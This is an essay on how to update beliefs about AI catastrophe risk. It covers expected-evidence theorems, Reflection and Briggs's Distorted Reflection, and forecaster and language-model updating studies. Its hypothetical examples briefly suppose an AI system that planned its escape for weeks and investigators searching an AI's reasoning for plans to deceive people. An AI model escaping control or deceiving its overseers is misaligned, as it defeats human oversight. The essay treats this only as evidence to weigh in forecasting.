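Two people discussing the same warning might agree that it has a 98% chance of occurring if AI will cause a catastrophe and a 9.8% chance if it won't, which makes it ten times as likely in the first case. If one of them starts with a 90% credence in catastrophe, she gives the warning an 89% chance, and seeing it raises her credence to 98.9%. If the other starts at 10%, he gives the warning only a 19% chance, and seeing it raises his credence to 53%. If she calmly says that everyone saw it coming, she is describing her own expectations, and he would be wrong to take her calm as a sign that the warning is weak evidence.

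People seem to treat weak and strong evidence as more alike than they are. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. For someone with a low credence in H, a warning she was sure would come is a very weak signal, so if the finding carries over, she is likely to overreact to it.

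### When to expect more worry

You should expect evidence to move your credence toward the truth on average, even though you can't predict which direction that will be. In the neighbour example, you start at 50% that she is home. If she is home, you have a 90% chance of ending at 75% and a 10% chance of ending at 12.5%, for an average of 68.75%. If she is out, the average is 31.25%. You consider the two cases equally likely, so your expected change is zero.

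This holds for any evidence. Of all the futures in which you end up with a credence of, say, 75%, you expect H to be true in 75%. So futures in which H is true are concentrated where your credence ends up high. In symbols, with c as your later credence,

average of c if H is true = (average of c²) / P(H)

The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, and the average of c is P(H), so the right-hand side is at least P(H).

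Carlsmith infers from this, as a rule of thumb, that people who think an AI catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to become less worried. He compares them with a scientist who doesn't believe in God. God could appear to her at any moment in a tower of flames, and she would then change her mind at once. Each moment that this doesn't happen should make her very slightly more confident that God doesn't exist, so she should expect to die with even less faith than she has now. An AI sceptic who privately expects to become more worried has some reason for suspicion. Carlsmith thinks his own estimate of 5% implied that the arguments for alarm would probably look weaker over time, and he doubts he would have said so if asked.

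But the rule of thumb has exceptions, because a credence that you expect to stay the same on average can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Katja Grace gave Carlsmith the example of a boat going down a river. You are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, and otherwise you will survive. Your credence that you will die is therefore 8%. At the one-mile point, there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and it will drop to zero. So you will probably become more worried at that point, even though you will probably survive.

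Of 100 such trips, 92 end in survival. The sign appears on 20 of those and not on the other 72, so the survivors' average credence in death at the one-mile point is 7.8%, slightly down from 8%. On the 8 trips that end in death, the average is 10%. The average credence therefore moves toward the truth in both groups, although most of the survivors become more worried.

Grace's other example is an ordinary car trip. You plan to leave at 3 p.m., and there is a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled. As 3 p.m. approaches and nothing has stopped you, your credence that you will have an accident today should rise gradually. Once you are driving, it should fall, because less and less of the drive remains.

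Someone sceptical about the danger of AI can still expect to become more worried for years. Suppose you think powerful AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2070 and would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if it did. Your credence in such a catastrophe is then 7%. As the technology arrives, you should expect that credence to rise toward 10%, and then to fall if things go well.

This works only if you can't tell a big waterfall from a small one until you are close to it. If the roar of a big one carries for miles, most travellers will hear nothing and be reassured well before they reach the edge. Carlsmith expects some clues like this about AI and wants people to search hard for them, but he thinks it is an open question how early they will come. The size of the rise is also fixed in advance. Missing the sign takes you from 8% to 10%. If you are at 50%, you must also have learned something about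 the size of the waterfall or stopped believing your earlier figures.

### How much movement to expect in total

Besides the limits on a single change or threshold, there is a limit on how much a credence should move in total, counting every rise and fall. Mathematicians measure this movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. A jump of 50 percentage points counts as 0.5², or 0.25, while fifty steps of 1 point together count as only 0.005.

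If your credence in a claim is p and you will eventually learn whether it is true, your total movement, meaning the sum of the squared changes in your credence, should average p(1 − p). If you will never learn for certain, the average is lower. For example, your credence that two coin tosses will both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, your credence drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, your credence rises to 50%, and the second toss then takes it to 100% or zero. The total movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 in either case. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

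To see why this works in general, call p(1 − p) your uncertainty. It is greatest at 50% and zero when you are certain. If your credence goes from p to c, a little algebra gives

(c − p)² − [p(1 − p) − c(1 − c)] = (2p − 1)(p − c)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, p is fixed and the average of c is p, so the expression averages zero. At every step, you should therefore expect as much movement as reduction in uncertainty. If you end up certain, your uncertainty has fallen by p(1 − p).

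Someone who gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and who will one day learn whether it did, should expect the squared changes in their credence to sum to 0.09. Nine changes of 10 points would add up to that, as would 900 changes of 1 point.

Thomas Kwa calculates in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a person whose credence in AI catastrophe starts at 50% and moves only in 1-point steps will take 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that comes to four or five steps a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice because large events account for much of the movement, but he guesses that an ideal market price for AI catastrophe would move by a point in about half of weeks.

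The result depends heavily on how the evidence arrives. The critic Lawrence pointed out that someone might put a 50% chance on catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expect no other evidence. Her credence would drop by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week and jump to 100% if the catastrophe came. She would satisfy the theorem while almost never making a 1-point change. In a later joint statement, both sides agreed that this pattern hardly ever fits a well-informed person, that frequent small changes can be rational, and that nobody should try to make them for their own sake.

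Repeated swings are harder to justify. Suppose someone at 20% foresees going up to 30%, back down to 20%, and so on, ten times over. By the 1/x limit, each climb from 20% to 30% has a probability of at most 2/3. Each return takes not-H from 70% to 80%, which has a probability of at most 7/8. Ten round trips therefore have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.5%. The total movement would be only 0.2, not far above the 0.16 she should expect from 20%, so anyone checking only the total would miss the problem. (Such swings may just mean that she can't keep all her evidence in mind at once.)

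### Testing real forecasters

Because total movement has a known average, you can test whether people update rationally without knowing what evidence they saw. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed such a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). The test compares how much people's credences move with how much their uncertainty shrinks. Too much movement suggests that they are overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew, while too little suggests that they are underreacting or favouring what they already believe.

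It takes a lot of data to show that someone is updating irrationally. The 2019 working-paper version gives cutoffs for a single series of credences that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, for which the expected movement is 0.25. A simple argument shows that a rational person has at most a 5% chance of a movement above 5, and a longer proof lowers that cutoff to about 2.07. Augenblick and Rabin think, based on simulations, that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would still take 131 swings of 10 points. There is no cutoff for too little movement in a single series, because a rational person may move to the truth in tiny steps.

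Their largest set of individual forecasts came from 3,408 volunteers, who made 593,218 probability estimates on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than they should have. This looks like a personal trait, since people whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, and the correlation reached 0.71 among the more active forecasters. Random error in the reported numbers could produce the same pattern, but the errors would have to be implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the forecaster was at 50%. The organizers paid the volunteers for taking part rather than for accuracy, which may have made the volunteers less careful.

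Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer, moving about 5% too much. A baseball website's algorithmic estimates of each team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little.

A forecaster can pass this test and still be wrong. Someone who ignores half the news will pass if she reacts correctly to the rest. The test also can't detect an error in a move that starts from exactly 50%, because the term 2p − 1 is then zero.

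Researchers have recently applied similar tests to language models, with results that seem to conflict. In a study by He and colleagues, six models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the credence it expressed at each stage. The researchers then checked whether the starting credence predicted the change, which it shouldn't. In 51 of 54 setups, higher starting credences went with larger rises, so the reasoning was reinforcing the models' initial views. On forecasting questions the average slope was 0.037, so at each reasoning step a model starting at 80% would move about 2 points further upward than one starting at 30%. Setups with steeper slopes also tended to produce less accurate forecasts. When two copies of a model debated each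 other instead, none of the 18 forecasting slopes differed reliably from zero.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite fault in five newer models. The models chose which chemistry and biology experiments to run and saw the results after each round. All five overreacted to the data, most of all in the first round. The researchers also found a flaw in the earlier measures. If a credence is recorded with random error, an estimate that happens to be too high will tend to be followed by an apparent fall, so even a rational reasoner will seem to overreact. The models still overreacted after the researchers corrected for this. The flaw can't explain what He and colleagues found, since it biases the slope in the other direction.

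In the first study, the models received no new information, and their opinions hardened as they reasoned. In the second, they received real but noisy data and gave it too much weight. Someone who asks a model how an AI warning should change her credence could run into the first problem if the model reasons without new information, or the second if it reads the news.

A single forecast can also change sharply without breaking any rule. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) follows AI forecasters as they research a question. One was asked whether a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. It started at 4%, because the word is uncommon, and ended at 95%, and the character did say it. Another found a reported high of $189.33 and gave a 98% chance that a price would reach $188 in a certain week. It dropped to 45% when it discovered that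 only prices after the market's creation counted. By the 1/x limit, each forecaster should have given such a change at most about a 4% chance at the start. A good forecaster who answers hundreds of questions will have a few cases like these. But if a fifth of its forecasts from such starting points changed this much, its initial forecasts would be far too confident.

### Long runs in one direction

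Someone whose credence in catastrophe has risen a little every few months for years may hear that she should "just update all the way". On this view, the trend shows where her credence is heading, and moving there slowly is stubborn.

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* replies that the theorem can require a steady rise. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone will work out how to make powerful AI safe, at a random moment in the next ten years, and a 50% chance that nobody will and there will be a catastrophe. The solution then has a 5% chance of arriving in each year. If it arrives in the first year, your credence in catastrophe falls from 50% to zero, and if it doesn't, your credence rises to 52.6%. Without a solution, your credence reaches 67% after five years and 91% after nine. There is a 55% chance that you will see nine rises in a row, and each of them will be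 correct. Going straight to 100% after five years would mean ignoring a one-in-three chance that the solution was still coming.

Credences can also drift downward for good reasons, but people tend to overstate what each quiet period shows. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers two theories about whether Vladimir Putin would respond to new Western weapons in Ukraine by using a tactical nuclear weapon. One theory says each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk, and the other says it carries none. If you start with even odds, three deliveries without a nuclear attack are weak evidence for safety and should lower your credence in the dangerous theory only from 50% to 48.5%.

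Alexander thinks that people make this mistake about AI when they point out that earlier, smaller models also prompted warnings and turned out to be safe. If each warning meant a small chance of disaster, the safe outcomes barely count against the warnings. The risk also grows as the systems become more powerful, as a drug's risk grows with the dose, so safety at one level is limited evidence of safety at the next. If the person giving the warnings had instead claimed a 90% chance of disaster each time, three safe outcomes would leave her theory with odds of about 1 to 1,000 against a rival that predicted no disaster, assuming the two had started out even.

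Some long runs of updates in one direction are less justified. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a person who raises her credence a little each time she hears that another expert has become convinced of something. If the experts are all relying on the same few results, she is counting those results repeatedly and should lower her credence again. Following the advice to update all the way would make her error worse.

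The advice is right, however, for a person who had one specific reason to think AI safe, saw it refuted, and has updated only slowly since. You can tell which position you are in by trying to name what would lower your credence, how likely it is to happen in the next year, and how far your credence would fall. In the first year of the ten-year example, a 5% chance of a 50-point fall offsets a 95% chance of a 2.6-point rise. If you expect your credence to rise next year and can't think of anything that would balance the rise, your credence should be higher today.

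Whether forecasters updated properly is much harder to judge from the record afterward. In *Learning about the Long Run* (2024), the economists Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson studied forecasts of American interest rates over several decades in which rates mostly fell. Professional forecasters kept expecting higher rates than occurred, and in hindsight their errors look predictable. But the economists showed that forecasters who don't know how the economy behaves over the long run, and who learn about it by Bayes' rule, can make the same kind of errors. The pattern is visible only in hindsight, because at the time forecasters had to allow for a recovery in rates that might well have come.

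### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of predictions with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that most were too low. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd reckons that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well.

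He includes his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Both forecasts were more bullish than most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

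These misses are weaker evidence that forecasters were irrational than their number suggests, because they have a common cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says that he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one. Suppose a forecaster thinks the faster trend is as likely as not to continue, and expects a benchmark score of 60% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Her best single estimate is 40%, which will turn out to be 20 points too low or 20 points too high. If she forecasts ten benchmarks in this way, she will probably be too low on all ten or too high on all ten, so ten misses in the same direction would tell you little more than one would.

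Todd also describes a mistake he could have avoided at the time. Progress on these tests tends to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first step as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%. After he corrected this and put more weight on the faster trend at the end of 2025, his forecasts improved.

The record justifies giving the fast trend more weight than people did in early 2025, correcting the mistake about the curve for anyone who made it, and trusting superforecasters less on how quickly AI will improve, despite their record on other subjects. It doesn't justify adding a fixed amount to every AI forecast. A forecaster who has corrected her errors should expect to be too high about as much as too low. Todd thinks his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too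 high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

The record also doesn't directly show how worried to be, because Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do, and these bear on H only through what each person thinks fast progress implies about it. Suppose someone in early 2025 gave fast progress a 30% chance, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it happened and 5% if it didn't. Her credence in catastrophe was then 9.5%, and if she has since learned only that progress was fast, it should now be 20%. Someone with the same conditional credences who gave fast progress a 90% chance was already at 18.5%, so her credence should have risen by only 1.5 points over the same 18 months.

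## Deciding whether your later belief deserves trust

The theorem and the limits on movement that follow from it describe someone who will update correctly. People who say that an AI incident would make them more worried are usually predicting how they will react, which may differ from the correct update. To account for an expected warning, you need P(H|E), the credence that the warning would justify. If you use your predicted reaction instead, any mistake in that reaction carries over into your current belief.

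Suppose someone gives an incident a 20% chance. She predicts that she will put H at 40% if it happens and at 5% if it doesn't, which averages to 12%. But on reflection, she decides that the incident would justify only 25%, and that the other 15 points would come from alarm. Using 25% instead of 40% lowers her average to 9%. To choose between 12% and 9%, she has to decide how far to trust the belief she expects to hold after the incident.

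### Reflection and the bets behind it

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that she should trust that person completely. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes his principle of Reflection as

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

According to Reflection, your credence in a claim A should be r on the supposition that you will later hold credence r in A. Your credence today should therefore equal the average of the credences you think you may later hold, weighted by how likely you think each one is. This is conservation of expected evidence without the assumption that you will reach those later credences by Bayes' rule. If the woman accepts Reflection, her credence now should be 12%.

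Van Fraassen used bets to argue for the principle. Suppose she stays at 9% because she discounts her later alarm. A bookmaker who knows no more about her than she does can then offer her three bets. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (Fuchs and Schack, 2011) describes the method.

1. Today she sells him, for $25, a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe. If the incident doesn't happen, they cancel the sale.
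2. Today she also pays him $2 for a ticket that pays $10 if the incident happens.
3. If the incident happens, she buys back the first ticket for $40.

Each bet is fair by the credences she holds when she makes it. If the incident happens, she loses $15 on the first ticket and gains $8 on the second, for a net loss of $7. If it doesn't, she loses $2 overall. The woman who lost money over GPT-6 had misjudged how she would react, but this one has predicted her reaction perfectly and can foresee the loss.

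In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) stopped relying on betting arguments because he thought they might rest on an oversimplified theory of how people decide. He instead considered a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. and revises it overnight by following a manual. Suppose the manual will bring the chance below 20% by 8 a.m. whatever the overnight data are. The evening forecast is then defective whether or not anyone bets on it. Van Fraassen concluded that your opinion today must lie within the range of opinions you think you may later hold, which is a weaker rule than averaging. Both 9% and 12% lie between 5% and 40%, so this rule can't settle the woman's question.

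The statistician Michael Goldstein had published the averaging rule in 1983. Fuchs and Schack show that it follows from Reflection:

Cr0(A) = the sum, over every possible r, of r × Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

In *Posterior Belief Assessment*, Williamson and Goldstein (2015) describe a later version that applies directly to the gap between 40% and 25%. They assume that if you are sure you will prefer one option to another at some future date, you shouldn't prefer the other one today. From this they derive that, for any evidence you might get, the credence you will actually hold afterwards must average out to the conditional credence you give today. The woman might end up above or below 25% after the incident, but her possible credences would have to average 25%. They regard their assumption as very weak because people are rarely sure what they will prefer, but the woman is sure, so for her it is as demanding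 as Reflection.

*Superconditioning* (2024) proves that you can represent a set of possible later credences as the results of learning something if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them to your present credence. So a foreseen change of mind that breaks this condition must involve something besides learning.

### When you shouldn't defer

Most of the early objections to Reflection resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that he would make a disastrous decision once he heard the sirens and so had his men chain him to the mast. Maher, in *Diachronic Rationality*, used a drunk-driving case, and Fuchs and Schack gave a similar one with numbers. In theirs, a sober man thinks he has a 1% chance of an accident if he drives home drunk. He knows that he will be drunk this evening and will then put the chance at one in a million. Under Reflection he should already agree that the drive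 is safe, which is absurd.

Briggs sorts other counterexamples by what goes wrong. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take it is no evidence that you can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will someday forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti at 10% of your dinners. Your credence that you ate it tonight will then be 10%, but it would be silly to hold that credence while you are eating it.

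Misleading evidence can also make a later belief untrustworthy. In Maher's example, a magician named Persi is so eloquent that he can make you certain of how a coin landed, even though he may only be guessing. Briggs adds an example in which a person's standards change. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would make her 90% confident that God exists, but her enrolment wouldn't be evidence for God.

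Christensen concludes that Reflection is false and that bets spread over time don't reveal irrational beliefs. He compares such bets to bets against a married couple with a joint bank account. A bookmaker can profit from any disagreement between them, yet neither has to adopt the other's opinions. Fuchs and Schack reply that the prospect of a loss gives the couple a good reason to talk until they agree. In their view, Reflection lets you detect a conflict between your credences but doesn't determine which one to change. The drinker, for example, can stay sober or give his keys to a friend. Briggs objects to Christensen that a person's earlier and later beliefs should fit together better than those of two strangers, because otherwise the person couldn't draw inferences or plan.

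Van Fraassen had also argued that anyone who updates by Bayes' rule must satisfy Reflection. As Briggs reports, Jonathan Weisberg showed in 2007 that this argument confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with those she thinks she might reach. The woman may respond to the incident perfectly, but while she suspects that she won't, she has a reason to discount her 40%. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) also disputes the betting argument. It argues that, without doubtful assumptions of infallibility, someone who updates by Bayes' rule but violates Reflection faces no sure loss, whereas someone who updates by a different rule still does.

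### Briggs's correction

Briggs keeps Reflection for people who have no doubts about how they will update. Qualified Reflection is

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

provided that two conditions hold for every body of evidence B you might receive. The first is

Cr0(Cr1(A|B) = Cr0(A|B)) = 1

which means you are certain that you will respond to the evidence as you now think right. The second is

Cr0(B | Cr1(B) = 1) = 1

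which means you are certain that whatever you come to accept as evidence will be true. If both hold, every route by which you could reach credence r runs through evidence that supports r by your present standards, so supposing that you will reach r should put you at r now.

Hardly anyone can be certain of both things. For everyone else there is Distorted Reflection, which subtracts the error you expect to make:

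Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D_r

D_r = the sum, over every W, of [r − Cr0(A|W)] × Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

Each W combines a possible body of evidence with the fact that your later belief is r. The term in square brackets is the amount by which r exceeds what that W supports, and D_r is the average of this amount. If you expect to react too weakly, D_r is negative.

Briggs works this out for Persi, who will report how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and otherwise he will guess. If he reports heads, you will become certain of heads. But half of his guesses are right, so on the supposition that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 95%. Your later certainty overshoots this by 5 points. Now suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but that you will believe him anyway. You should then be certain of heads after nine in ten of his reports of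 heads, but only 50% confident after the other one in ten. The average overshoot is still 5 points.

The woman could arrive at her 25% in a similar way. Suppose that in a quarter of the incidents that would take her to 40%, the records would show that the system had planned its escape for weeks, which would justify 40%. The rest would justify only 20%. She would overshoot by 20 points in three quarters of cases, or 15 points on average. Subtracting 15 from 40 gives the 25% she uses in today's average, which stays at 9%.

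She should also correct her reaction in the other branch if it needs correcting. Without an incident, she might drift down to 2% because she would stop thinking about the subject, although the quiet would justify only a fall to 5%. Her uncorrected reactions of 40% and 2% would then average 9.6%, which is close to the right answer only because the two errors nearly cancel. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock defended Reflection with a character who is similarly lucky. As Briggs describes him, "Rational Joe" sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it, so his average comes out right.

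She can't get the size of her error from Distorted Reflection. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, and D_r is only the difference between r and the credence she should have on the supposition that she will reach r. The best source for the 25% is a likelihood ratio. To go from 9% to 25%, she must think the incident about 3.4 times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Going from 9% to 40% requires a ratio of about 6.7. If she can defend the first ratio but not the second, she has grounds for attributing the extra 15 points to alarm.

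The bookmaker can still take her money. Briggs explains this by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, but someone who suspects that she does is doubting herself, and she may be coherent and have good evidence for the suspicion. The woman loses only because she will buy back the ticket at $40 when she is alarmed, a reaction she already doubts. Her credences today can be sound. She can protect herself as the drinker does, by arranging not to trade right after an incident.

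Briggs is not persuaded by one supposed counterexample, the one most like waiting for an AI warning. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries after three months, and for good reasons. If she expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to weigh it properly, she should lower her credence now, even though she doesn't have that evidence yet. Someone who expects good evidence of danger from AI, on balance, but puts off worrying until it arrives is making the same mistake the scientist would make by waiting.

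### The nervous flyer

Carlsmith considers someone with a flying phobia who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise that estimate today. But on AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have much more data. He calls this a judgment call.

The flyer's case is easy because she learns nothing on board about the aircraft's safety, and accident records show that her estimate on the ground is the better one. After an AI incident, however, you would know things you don't know today. There is also no record of how often such incidents come before a catastrophe, so nobody can look up whether your calm or frightened estimate is closer to the truth.

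A later belief can also be better than the conditional credence you would have given beforehand. Fuchs and Schack describe a physicist who has forgotten how he set a filter and measures 4,000 photons to find out, recording each result as a zero or a one. About half are ones, so his initial probabilities give the next digit a roughly 50% chance of being a one. Then he notices that his results match the first 4,000 binary digits of π. He is now 99% sure that the next digit will match too, and they argue that this is not incoherent. He would be foolish to stick to 50% just because he had once committed to it.

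Carlsmith also supports trusting the view from up close by comparing a journalist, who may have the accurate count of casualties, with a soldier on the ground, who knows what a casualty is. The comparison partly weakens his case, because a credence in H is more like the journalist's count. Being near an alarming system could teach you how terrible a catastrophe would be without teaching you how probable it is. Still, someone who has never really taken in what "superintelligence" means is badly placed to estimate what would happen if people built one.

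He applies the same trust when the news is good. If he met an advanced AI and found it less frightening than he had expected, he would take that as evidence that he is missing something today, rather than assume that his later self was biased. This is a useful safeguard because Briggs's correction is easy to abuse. A sceptic can dismiss the worry she foresees as panic while counting the calm she foresees as learning, and a worried person can do the reverse. Both need a reason to treat the two changes differently. The flyer has one, because she knows that she has a phobia and that it only ever pushes her estimate up.

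### Sorting the causes of a change

Most foreseen changes of mind have several causes, and only some of them belong in P(H|E).

| Cause | Question to ask yourself |
|---|---|
| New facts | What would I know then that I don't know now, and how much more likely is it if H is true? |
| Better attention | Could I reach the same view today by thinking about what I already know? |
| Mood | Would I give the same number a month later if I had learned nothing else? |
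| The crowd | What do the people who would persuade me know that I don't? |
| Selective reporting | Would I have heard about it if the result had been reassuring? |

New facts count in full. Better attention counts as well, but it affects both branches. Suppose an incident would finally make you read an old paper that takes your credence from 9% to 12%. The paper's argument is just as good if no incident happens, so you shouldn't multiply its effect by the 20% chance of an incident. You can read the paper this week. (No one has time to read everything, which is a separate difficulty.)

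It's harder than it sounds to tell when mood is affecting your belief. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well with AI, while on others the argument for catastrophe strikes him as oddly specific. If your answer after an incident would depend on the kind of day you were having, the average of what you would say over several weeks is a better guide. But a justified worry can also fade, because people get used to things quickly. If you can't name a reason that has changed since you were alarmed, you may only have got used to the danger.

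Briggs points out that the agnostic might see her time at university as an education, as a corruption of her judgment, or as some of each. The same distinction helps in judging the effect of the crowd. Someone about to join an AI safety organization might expect her credence to reach 50% within a year. If it will rise because her colleagues show her test results that outsiders haven't seen, the expected rise should affect her credence today, in proportion to the chance that the results will be alarming. If she will simply pick up her colleagues' opinions, it shouldn't. If she expects both, she can subtract the part of the rise that comes from picking up their opinions.

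Selective reporting can mislead someone who reasons well about everything she reads. Suppose researchers run 20 tests on a new model and 4 have alarming results. Newspapers cover all 4 and just 1 of the 16 reassuring ones. A reader who takes the five stories as typical will think the model fails 80% of its tests, when it fails 20%. Her evidence is that an alarming story appeared, and if such a story would probably have appeared whether or not H was true, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

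It is also worth checking whether you have forgotten anything relevant, because forgetting can raise or lower your credence without any new evidence. By 2030 you may have forgotten several incidents that came to nothing, or the argument that first worried you. If you write down your reasons along with your credence, you can use them later.

### When it is unclear what the evidence supports

The correction assumes the woman can tell, at least roughly, what credence the incident would justify. The philosophers Bernhard Salow and Kevin Dorst have studied what would follow if people couldn't always tell what their evidence supports. In that case, even a rational person might be able to predict which way her credence would shift, and by how much on average.

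Dorst's example is a word puzzle. You see a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, and a fair coin decides whether the string has a solution (here, "planet"). You start at 50%. If there is a word and you are able to spot it, you should be certain, because the evidence is in front of you. If there is no word, you can't rule out that you have missed one, so perhaps you should fall only to one third. The average of 100% and 33.3% is 66.7%, so you can expect the rational credence to rise by about 17 points, and it moves toward the truth whether or not there is a word. But you can't account for this by starting at 67%, because the coin is fair.

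The example works only if you can't tell which credence is rational. If you could tell that one third was the right response, you could infer that there was no word, since you should otherwise have been certain. The example also depends on counting a word you could have spotted, but didn't, as part of your evidence. Suppose instead that your evidence is only whether you have found a word, and that you find half of those that exist. You then have a 25% chance of reaching certainty and a 75% chance of falling to one third, so your expected credence is 50%. Salow saw that if people couldn't always tell what their evidence was, they could steer themselves toward a belief they wanted by choosing the right inquiry. He thought this impossible and concluded that people can always tell what their evidence is, whereas Dorst accepts that rational beliefs can drift.

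Some inquiries into AI are lopsided in the same way as the puzzle. An investigator who searches the records of a system's reasoning will recognize an explicit plan to deceive people if she spots one, but if she finds nothing, she can't be sure she didn't miss one. If Dorst is right, she might reasonably expect the search to make her more worried on average. But the objection doesn't favour worry in general, because someone who searches for a fatal flaw in the argument for catastrophe might, for the same reason, expect to become less worried.

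Describing a warning precisely leaves less room for this kind of drift, because anyone can tell whether it has happened, and you can think beforehand about what it would show. If the woman is unsure whether the incident would justify 25% or 40%, she can use a number in between, depending on how plausible she finds each.

One test of a foreseen change in belief is whether it would bring you closer to the truth, on average, whichever answer is true. The drift in the word puzzle passes, but her foreseen alarm fails if she is confident in the 25%. Take 1,000 futures that match her corrected numbers. The incident happens in 200 of them, and 50 of those end in catastrophe, as do 40 of the other 800. That leaves 910 safe futures, 150 with the incident and 760 without it. If she goes to 40% in the 150 and 5% in the 760, her credence across the safe futures averages 10.8%, up from 9%, so she would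 move further from the truth, on average, if no catastrophe is coming. If she went to 25% after the incident instead, the average would fall to 8.3%.

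## Applying the rule when you cannot think everything through

The woman who expects to overreact can correct for this only because she has some idea of how large an update the incident would justify. Most people have never worked that out. After an incident, they may spend a week thinking about things they already knew and arrive at a probability they couldn't have predicted.

### Why the theorem seems to ask too much

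The rules of probability require that if A implies B, you are at least as confident of B as you are of A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how demanding this is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, and she must give it probability zero if it is false. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, but the rules forbid this. They require what philosophers call "logical omniscience".

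The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the work cost more than the prize.

Preparing for AI warnings could be just as wasteful. Suppose someone lists 20 possible warnings. These could occur in 1,048,576 combinations, each of which might call for a different credence. At an hour each, working nonstop, she would need about 120 years to consider them all. If she waits, events will rule out most of the combinations, and she can spend a week on one that has come about. That may be the best plan for a bounded reasoner, meaning someone with limited time, memory and computing power who has not drawn every consequence of what they know. On this view, a jump from 10% to 25% after an incident needn't mean she made a mistake, because the 10% was a placeholder for reasoning she hadn't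 done, and only after the incident could she tell which reasoning to do.

Faster computers wouldn't remove the difficulty, because Bayesian updating is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) examines which Bayesian calculations an algorithm can carry out at all. It also surveys economists who treat thinking as a scarce resource, among them Roy Radner, who took account of the computation, memory and delay that thinking involves.

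*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) answers the NP-hardness objection by arguing that approximate Bayesian methods still do better than ignoring uncertainty. This is a fair answer to anyone who would give up on probabilities altogether. But the person with 20 warnings can accept it and still ask why her rough estimate of 10% should already reflect conclusions she hasn't reached.

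### Changing your mind without new evidence

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem of logical omniscience by 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player can see the whole board, yet her estimate of her chance of winning may change as she works through the moves.

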